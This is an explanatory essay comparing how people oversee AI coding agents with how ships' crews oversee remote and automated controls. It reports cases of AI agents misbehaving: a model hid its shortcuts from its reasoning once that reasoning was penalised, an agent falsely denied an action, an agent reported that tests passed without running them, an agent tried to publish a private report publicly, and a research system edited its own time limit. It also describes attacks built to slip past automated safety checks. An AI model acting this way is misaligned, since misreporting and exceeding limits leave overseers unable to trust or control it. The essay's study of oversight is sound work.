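Waymo hasn't published the number of requests, but a rough calculation shows how a pool of 70 assistants could keep up for months and then fall behind within minutes. Suppose each request takes 20 seconds, so the pool can answer 210 a minute. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, 50 arrive every minute and the assistants are idle three-quarters of the time. If 800 cars all send a request in the same minute during a power cut, the last car waits nearly four minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

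Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The weakness was that so many requests had the same cause. Staffing based on the average number of requests offers little protection when one event causes hundreds of cars to send the same request.

At a hearing in March 2026, a city supervisor objected that assistants in the Philippines had been judging conditions in San Francisco. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that their location had made no difference. He was probably right about the delays, because a connection from the Philippines adds about a tenth of a second and the cars were waiting for minutes. Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they send fewer requests, and says it can bring in staff more easily during a major incident. Reducing requests should help more than adding staff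 who would be idle on most days, but the software then crosses more junctions where the traffic lights are out without a person checking its decision.

Waymo's representatives would not say at the hearing how its staffing compares with its fleet when all its cars are operating, or at what point it would increase capacity. At the ratio it published in February, 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants on duty. The company expects to need fewer because requests per mile have been falling.

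Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move the cars in a particular order. This is difficult if each request goes to a different assistant as a separate problem, because each assistant could understand one car's situation without anyone understanding the whole jam.

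### What the overseer of an AI agent sees

Suppose an accountant's software has been getting invoices wrong, and a developer tells an AI agent to fix it. The developer can follow the work in five ways:

- The agent may present a plan before it starts, such as correcting the rounding rule and adding a test. If its first attempt fails, it may do something that wasn't in the plan.
- While it works, it may request approval to run a command. The developer sees the command, but not necessarily everything the command will affect.
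- A log lists the commands it ran, the files it changed and the results. The log is the fullest record and can be far too long to read.
- The agent writes a summary when it finishes. This is short, but it is the agent's own account.
- The developer can inspect the finished work, meaning the changed code and the results of any tests.

An approval request can be harder to judge than it looks. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code, describes a case from inside the company in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check stopped it. A person reviewing the request would have had to notice that the site was public and remember that the report was not.

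Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found four kinds of oversight among developers who use AI agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it in progress and reviewed the result. The first two happen before the work starts and can prevent mistakes, so a study that counts only the errors people catch afterwards will miss part of their oversight.

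Developers had trouble reviewing code they hadn't written, and some thought passing tests guaranteed that it was correct. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. If no test includes a refund, the invoice program can pass them all and still get every refund wrong.

### From doing the work to reviewing it

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. A developer who delegates a task of that length gets back more than three working days' worth of work at once, and on these figures there is an even chance that the work is wrong.

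The amount of work to review has also grown. In its October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would contribute over 4,500. Reading each line for five seconds would take more than six hours, leaving little time to think about what the code does, so engineers must choose what to read closely or have other software check the code.

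The change was already under way before these models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that from August to December 2025, its own staff went from stepping in an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among all users, the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds without interruption. The longest stretches, one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January.

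Many organisations gave their agents less autonomy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use across 26 fields. In 68% of them, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

How much of an agent's work people need to review depends on more than its accuracy. In another comparison cited there, two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Presumably the second system's doubtful answers were easier to identify.

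### Approving by habit

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked users to approve each action that could have side effects. They approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the requests. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

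We would expect this decline if people approve by habit. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who clicked without reading would have reached their fiftieth request sooner, which could explain some of the difference.

The testers worked in a practice environment, where a bad command could not harm anything they cared about. Developers may well read more carefully when their own data are at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to run the study, since it was about to replace most approval requests with an automatic check. Even so, developers would have to be several times more careful at work than the testers were for their approvals to offer much protection.

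The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers had refused six of the 116 it let through, so adding human review to the automatic check would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

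By June 2026, almost half of those using the command-line version had already written a rule to avoid approval requests for some commands. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Some ships' engineers bypass noisy alarm circuits for a similar reason.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. A plan comes once, before the work starts, and concerns what the user wants, while users may have to review dozens of commands in an afternoon, often about technical details. The rejection rate suggests that people still make decisions when the question is rare and worth their time. It doesn't show that they are good at finding dangers in plans, because they may have rejected many plans simply because they preferred a different approach.

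### Finding errors in finished work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). Several said they read less closely when they were busy or when the system had been right many times before. One recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Another described long sessions of replying "yes", "no" or that something hadn't worked, without thinking about the content. So the number of messages a person sends is poor evidence of how well they are supervising.

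They then had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the checks fail, or had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and they were often highly confident when they missed them.

The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and several bodily signals, and saw that many were actively checking. But the checks were generic, such as running the program to see whether it worked. To find a silent defect, a person has to think of an input that would expose it, such as a refund in the invoice program. Some participants produced evidence of the defect but misread it. In Endsley's terms, they failed at comprehension, since the information was in front of them.

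*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested whether a better display would help people supervise an agent that operates a computer, in the last of its three user studies. With the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, people missed small errors that changed the result. The new display showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An organisation with a lot to check might still want the new display for its speed, as long as nobody takes the extra confidence as a sign of greater accuracy.

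In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic studied what people learn from work they hand over to AI. They had 52 software developers, most of them junior, complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The developers with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

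The assistant in that study answered questions in a chat window and wrote code on request, so the developers still did more of the work than people who use agents do, and the loss of understanding could be larger with an agent. But the developers were learning something new, and an expert who delegates a routine job may have little left to learn from it. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty", which is weak evidence of the loss of skill that Bainbridge had predicted for plant operators.

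None of these studies measured situational awareness as SAGAT does. Anthropic's experiment with the testers measured only whether they refused a dangerous command. Dissanayake and colleagues measured error detection and confidence, and their eye-tracking adds some evidence about perception. The display study also measured error detection and confidence. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested comprehension of how the library worked, not of what was happening at a given moment. To measure awareness, an experimenter could stop an agent halfway through a job and ask its overseer which files the agent had changed, whether it was working on live data or a copy, and what it would do next.

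### How experienced users supervise

Many Claude Code users stop approving every action as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, which suggests they had not simply become complacent. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the work proceed and step in when it goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32% of interruptions, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

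This is good evidence that experienced users supervise differently, but weaker evidence that they supervise well. An agent that doesn't stop for approval has longer turns, which give users more time to interrupt each one. If turns became twice as long, users could interrupt nearly twice as many of them without watching any more closely. People who dislike working with agents may also have given up long before their 750th session. The study counted interruptions, but not the errors that users should have interrupted but didn't.

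The agent also helps users by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Like a robotaxi's request, these questions alert a person to a problem without requiring constant watching. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments. It can't ask about a mistake it hasn't detected, so it is least likely to ask about the silent defects that people also miss.

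### Whether the agent's own account is reliable

Much of what an overseer reads is the agent's own writing. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check it, themselves or with software, for signs of shortcuts, such as changing a failing test instead of fixing the program.

In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Because the penalty applied to what the model wrote, the model could avoid it by leaving a shortcut out of the text as well as by not taking it. A person who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving much better than it was.

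This was an accident in one training run, not a planned experiment, so it can't show how large the effect would be in other models. But Google had nothing to gain by exaggerating it, and cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy removes one incentive for a model to leave things out, but it doesn't ensure that the written reasoning is complete, since the 11.2% is also a substantial share.

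An agent's final report can also be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied an action it had taken. Agents can mislead by mistake, too. An agent that misreads a test result may report that it fixed the invoice program, and a developer who relies on that report will be just as wrong.

A developer can get around this by looking at evidence the agent didn't write. The surrounding software can log each command as it runs, and the developer can write a test for refunds and keep it where the agent can't edit it. But nobody is likely to read the whole log of a 27-hour job.

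Automatic checks such as Anthropic's can review every action without fatigue. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check with artificial attacks designed to get past it. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. A developer who relies on such a check sees a warning only when it blocks something. In the experiment with the testers, Anthropic's check let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and the developer would have seen no warning for those.

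## What carries over from ships to software and what does not

Several researchers have compared people who oversee AI with people who supervise older kinds of automation, though they mostly draw on aircraft and process plants rather than ships. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that the difficulties Bainbridge described apply equally to AI, and adds five more. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the very skills that oversight requires. Applied to ships, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

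1. Remote control took local feedback away from the people in charge of ships.
2. This lowered their situational awareness.
3. People who oversee AI agents are in a relevantly similar position.
4. Therefore, their situational awareness is lower too.

An argument by analogy doesn't prove its conclusion, and it is only as strong as the similarity in whatever caused the effect. The experience of ships' crews may have a lot to do with software if they lost awareness because they had stopped doing the work themselves, but it has little to do with software if they lost it because they could no longer smell hot oil.

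### What the ships establish

The premise about local feedback is too broad. US regulations, reproduced in Lexaris' *46 CFR Part 62*, define local control as control from a place where a person can directly manipulate and observe the equipment and its output. By this definition, a steamship officer had no local control of the engine before the lever came to the bridge, and the lever gave him direct control. But engineers did lose local feedback when they left the engine room, and operators ashore lose it now, so the analogy can rest on those two groups.

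It is harder to show that their awareness fell, because nobody measured it before and after. The main shore-control experiments had no comparison group aboard a ship. The 1990 study of crew sizes found that ship losses fell as engine rooms emptied, and Jamieson and Skraaning found that nuclear operators' measured awareness rose with more automation. Endsley cites a review that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing, but a list of accidents can't show that awareness fell on average.

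Endsley also claims, more cautiously, that automation makes awareness more variable, which fits this mixed evidence better. A driver using an autopilot has more time to look around and may sometimes know more about the traffic than a driver who is steering. At other times the driver's attention drifts. In a study of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% believed the autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Safety depends on how much someone knows when something fails, so an unchanged average level of awareness could hide dangerous lapses.

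The evidence from ships therefore supports a narrower premise, that people who lose local feedback know less about whatever their instruments don't cover and that their awareness may become less reliable.

### How overseeing an agent differs

Software has no smell, heat or vibration, so a developer sitting beside the server would learn nothing they couldn't learn from home. The surrounding software can also record all of an agent's actions for the developer to replay, whereas the *Bright Field* had no voyage data recorder. These differences count heavily against the analogy if the trouble on ships was missing information.

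In Billings's terms, the developer's attainable awareness is high, but their actual awareness depends on whether they read the record. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar interviewed rarely watched their agents work, but they noticed rough cues such as an unusually long run, much as an engineer might suspect a pump that sounds wrong. Better displays make the record easier to understand. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' work with 93% accuracy, up from 80% with an existing display, and *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a similar benefit in a test with 20 people. But the researchers had asked these people to study the record, which a busy developer may never open.

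An agent may also act far faster than a ship. Suppose two ships are six nautical miles apart and closing at 15 knots. They will meet in 24 minutes. In that time, an agent that makes 20 tool calls a minute (single actions, such as opening a file or running a command) will make 480. A developer who spent 10 seconds checking each call would need 80 minutes.

This comparison makes the agent look harder to supervise than it is. Many of the 480 calls may only open a file, and the developer can pause the agent to think, while the ships keep moving. But speed is a serious problem when the agent doesn't wait. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a person in the loop has no meaningful control if they arrive after the change that matters. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests reducing the speed or scope of an AI system's decisions to suit its human supervisors.

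Stepping in at the first mistake isn't always useful either. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents browsing the web or using office software, and found that the agents recovered from 725 without help. In 172 of those cases, the agent gave no visible sign of having recognised the error, so someone watching would have had little reason to expect a recovery. Newer models may recover more often.

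One person may oversee many agents, like an operator ashore with six ships. The two jobs are much alike if the agents are changing live systems. If they are writing code, the finished work can wait safely in a queue, whereas an unattended ship can drift into danger. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 people, found that experienced developers gave agents only a few tasks at a time and kept complex work for themselves. Agents can now complete much longer tasks, so this habit may not have lasted.

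Agents are also likely to make the same mistakes as each other. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives this as one reason to doubt comparisons between AI systems and human employees. If ten agents use the same model, all ten may misread an instruction in the same way, and a developer may take their agreement as confirmation. Officers on ten ships are less likely to all make the same wrong turn, though ten ships with the same navigation software might.

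### When the agent writes the report

A software agent often writes a report of its own work, unlike a pressure gauge on a ship's engine. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with logs that the surrounding software recorded, using 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one in eleven of the session's actions.

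Omissions aren't a fault in themselves, because a short report has to leave out most of a long log. But reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a developer can't take an incomplete report as a warning of bad work.

Claims about results are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests passed, but according to its log it had only searched the test files and never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action in the log for 63. They drew the sample from claims that simple matching rules had failed to settle, so this isn't the general rate of unsupported claims. A small AI model that checked the same claims accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported ones. A stronger model might do better, but the result is a reason not to leave all the checking to another AI.

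They also tested whether reports drift towards the agent's original plan. They reduced the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* to sequences of six kinds of action, and calculated:

drift = *C*(*R*, *P*) − *C*(*R*, *L*)

Here *C* is the largest share of the report's steps that also appear, in the same order, in the other sequence. Suppose an agent plans to read the invoice program, edit it and run the tests. It then reads and edits the program twice without running anything, but reports an edit and a test run. Both reported steps are in the plan, so *C*(*R*, *P*) is 1. Only the edit is in the log, so *C*(*R*, *L*) is 0.5 and the drift is +0.5.

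Drift rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation results from how drift is calculated. If the log contains every planned step in order, any steps that the report shares with the plan are also in the log, so drift can't be positive. The claims checked by hand are therefore better evidence that reports mislead people than the correlation is.

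People on ships have also given misleading accounts. The *Royal Majesty*'s second officer told the master that he had seen a buoy when he had not, because the GPS showed the ship on track. An agent's claim that the tests passed is closer to the officer's report than to a gauge reading. Endsley adds that fluent language hides the cues people normally use to judge information, such as its source and whether other data conflict with it. After the accident in Google's training of Gemini 4 Argon, a model more often took shortcuts without mentioning them, which suggests the same caution about what an agent writes while it works. An agent's overseer may be worse off in this respect than an engineer with a panel of gauges.

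### Discretion and undoing mistakes

Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents are harder to oversee than much earlier automation because people delegate discretion to them as well as action. An autopilot decides how much rudder to use, but it doesn't choose the destination or rewrite its own limits. Passi and Singh give the example of The AI Scientist, a research system Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran over a time limit, it tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

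A software agent's discretion makes projection harder. An officer who orders 10 degrees of rudder knows what working steering gear will do, but a developer who asks for a bug fix may not foresee how the agent will fix it. The agent's behaviour may also change with its next update, whereas an officer may sail with the same steering gear for years. Endsley warns that people's understanding of a learning system can go out of date. Both differences make the agent's overseer more likely to lack awareness.

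Mistakes are often easier to undo in software than on a ship. The blogger tonyh2021 (2026), in *AI Code Is Self-Driving?*, argues that the comparison between coding agents and self-driving cars fails because a developer can go back to an earlier version of the code, while a car that has drifted left has already drifted. Some software actions cannot be undone, however. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, points out that if an agent deletes a server holding live customer data and there is no backup, the data may be gone for good.

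In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection, 0.3% of actions matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. At that rate, the 480 calls in the example would include one or two such commands. The list omits some irreversible acts, such as emailing a confidential report to the wrong person. Still, most coding mistakes are easier to correct than a collision, provided someone notices them.

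### What "local" could mean in software

On a ship, whether control is local depends on where a person stands. Sitting closer to a computer makes no difference in software, so "local" has to describe how a person interacts with the work. The American definition is still useful because its test is whether someone can directly manipulate and observe both the equipment and its output.

People can keep this contact by doing part of the work themselves. A developer told Dhanorkar that when an agent's plan kept missing the point, they wrote the crucial piece of code themselves. Another read and approved every line, because colleagues making decisions relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debate a similar choice for automated cars, where a driver and the automation can take turns steering or steer together, with the driver feeling the automation's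 input through the wheel. Developers have no such continuous contact with an agent's work. A developer who writes the rounding rule for invoices will understand that rule, but not necessarily the other files the agent changed.

Running the program lets the developer observe its output. One participant in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* read in an agent's log that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, but the shopping cart in the browser contained only two. The participant could have caught the mistake by looking at the cart, as a ship's officer checks the rudder indicator after giving a helm order. But running or testing a program shows only how it behaves on the inputs that someone tries.

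A developer can also read the raw log, which is fuller than the agent's summary but may record that the agent pressed a button without showing whether anything happened. Following the agent's steps can also give false confidence. In another of the three studies reported there, 12 people judged agents' answers using different displays. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between displays, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

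Running the program therefore seems closest to an engineer's local feedback, because the developer sees the result directly. Doing some of the work gives the developer the understanding needed to interpret that result. The raw log is more like a very detailed instrument panel.

### Who loses awareness

Whether moving to oversight lowers a person's awareness depends on what they did before. A developer who used to write code by hand is like the engineer who left the engine room. One developer in Dhanorkar's study said "my understanding of it is very surface level" about code they hadn't created, and had trouble making a change as small as a font size. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 12 of 16 participants worried about missing errors that they would have caught by hand. These self-reports fit the analogy, but they don't measure what people missed.

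An accountant who used to ask a programmer for changes is more like the officer who got engine controls on the bridge. The accountant never understood the code, but can now have it changed and see the result within minutes. However, there is no longer a programmer involved who might have objected that the change would break the tax return.

In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz prefer a comparison with aviation, in which the person is the pilot and the AI a subordinate co-pilot. Their warnings from aviation largely follow Bainbridge's and include people's tendency to trust automation too much. Making Science Public's *From copilot to co-existence* (2026) criticises the metaphor and cites Sarkar's paper "When copilot becomes autopilot", which argues that people are already moving towards giving up control. It also suggests that the word "copilot" lets companies promise investors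 a capable AI while promising users an obedient one. This is a good objection to the name, but the warnings from aviation don't depend on the name, and they matter more if people are giving up control.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that people only have to evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The tasks do differ, but Mitchell and colleagues' evidence that AI use weakens people's thinking includes self-reports and a study of brain activity in people writing essays, neither of which shows how well anyone oversees an agent. Experienced Claude Code users do supervise differently from beginners, so people adapt to some extent, though nobody has shown that they adapt well enough.

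Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible danger that steering engines don't have. Companies commonly train models on human feedback. If tired overseers approve output because it sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may lead models to produce more of it, which would make the next overseer's job harder. This is still a hypothesis, but it gives companies a reason not to treat every approval as a sign of good work.

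The analogy is therefore good reason to expect that developers who stop writing code will know less about its details, but much weaker reason to expect that people who never wrote code will lose anything.

### Four devices from ships

Some devices that keep a ship's crew informed have rough counterparts in software. US rules in the eCFR require a rudder-angle indicator independent of the main steering control, so that a fault in the control doesn't also falsify the reading. For the invoice program, the counterpart is a check that the agent neither wrote nor can change, such as a set of invoices the accountant has worked out by hand. The comparison is imperfect because a rudder's angle is a single number, while a program can be wrong in many ways and someone has to decide what to check. An agent may also be able to edit its own tests, whereas a steering engine can't tamper with its indicator.

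The plan that an agent presents before it starts work serves a similar purpose to the engineer's reply on a ship's engine order telegraph. British regulations, in *Boilers and Machinery* (2020), require the telegraph to show both the order and the response on the bridge and in the machinery space. A plan can be more informative than the engineer's reply because it shows both that the order arrived and how the agent interpreted it. But a mismatch is obvious on a telegraph, which has only a few fixed positions, and can be missed in a plan. For example, "correct the rounding" might mean rounding each line of an invoice or only the total, and a plan that repeats the developer's words doesn't show which one the agent will do.

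A plan is also not a reliable guide to what the agent will do. Dhanorkar found that developers relied heavily on the plan as a faithful picture of the agent's work, but the agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection skipped an average of 28% of their planned steps. Straying from the plan isn't necessarily bad, since developers were no more likely to change the agent's code after it had done so. Some developers described in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) keep the plan visible throughout the job, which makes departures easier to notice.

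The rules allow remote control of a ship's engine from only one place at a time, with an indicator at each place showing which one is active. The *John S. McCain* collision shows how much depends on the crew noticing such an indicator. A software team can similarly let only one agent at a time change a file. But a team often wants several agents to work at once on separate copies, which it merges afterwards. Merging tools can flag two changes to the same line, but may miss two changes that conflict in meaning. If one agent starts storing prices with tax included and another adds tax to every invoice, the changes may merge without a warning and customers will pay tax twice.

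Under the US rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, a ship's manual station must be able to override every remote and automatic station and work independently of them, so an engineer there can keep the ship moving after stopping the automation. A developer who stops an agent, however, is left with half-finished work. Passi and Singh note that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. One developer in Dhanorkar's study found that redirecting an agent didn't get it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

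Engineers' inspection rounds correspond to audits of finished work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing agents' summaries with their logs, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Planted errors would show whether reviewers were still paying attention, which an ordinary round doesn't test. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

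The comparison with rounds is weakest when every job is different. An engineer feels the same bearing each night and knows how warm it should be, but a reviewer may have no earlier job to compare with. Random checks can also miss rare faults. Suppose agents finish 400 jobs in a month, 4 of them with a serious hidden error, and a reviewer checks 20 at random. Even if the reviewer catches every error in those 20, the chance of finding at least one of the four is only about 19%. It is better to check the jobs where a mistake would do the most harm, provided the reviewer can identify them.
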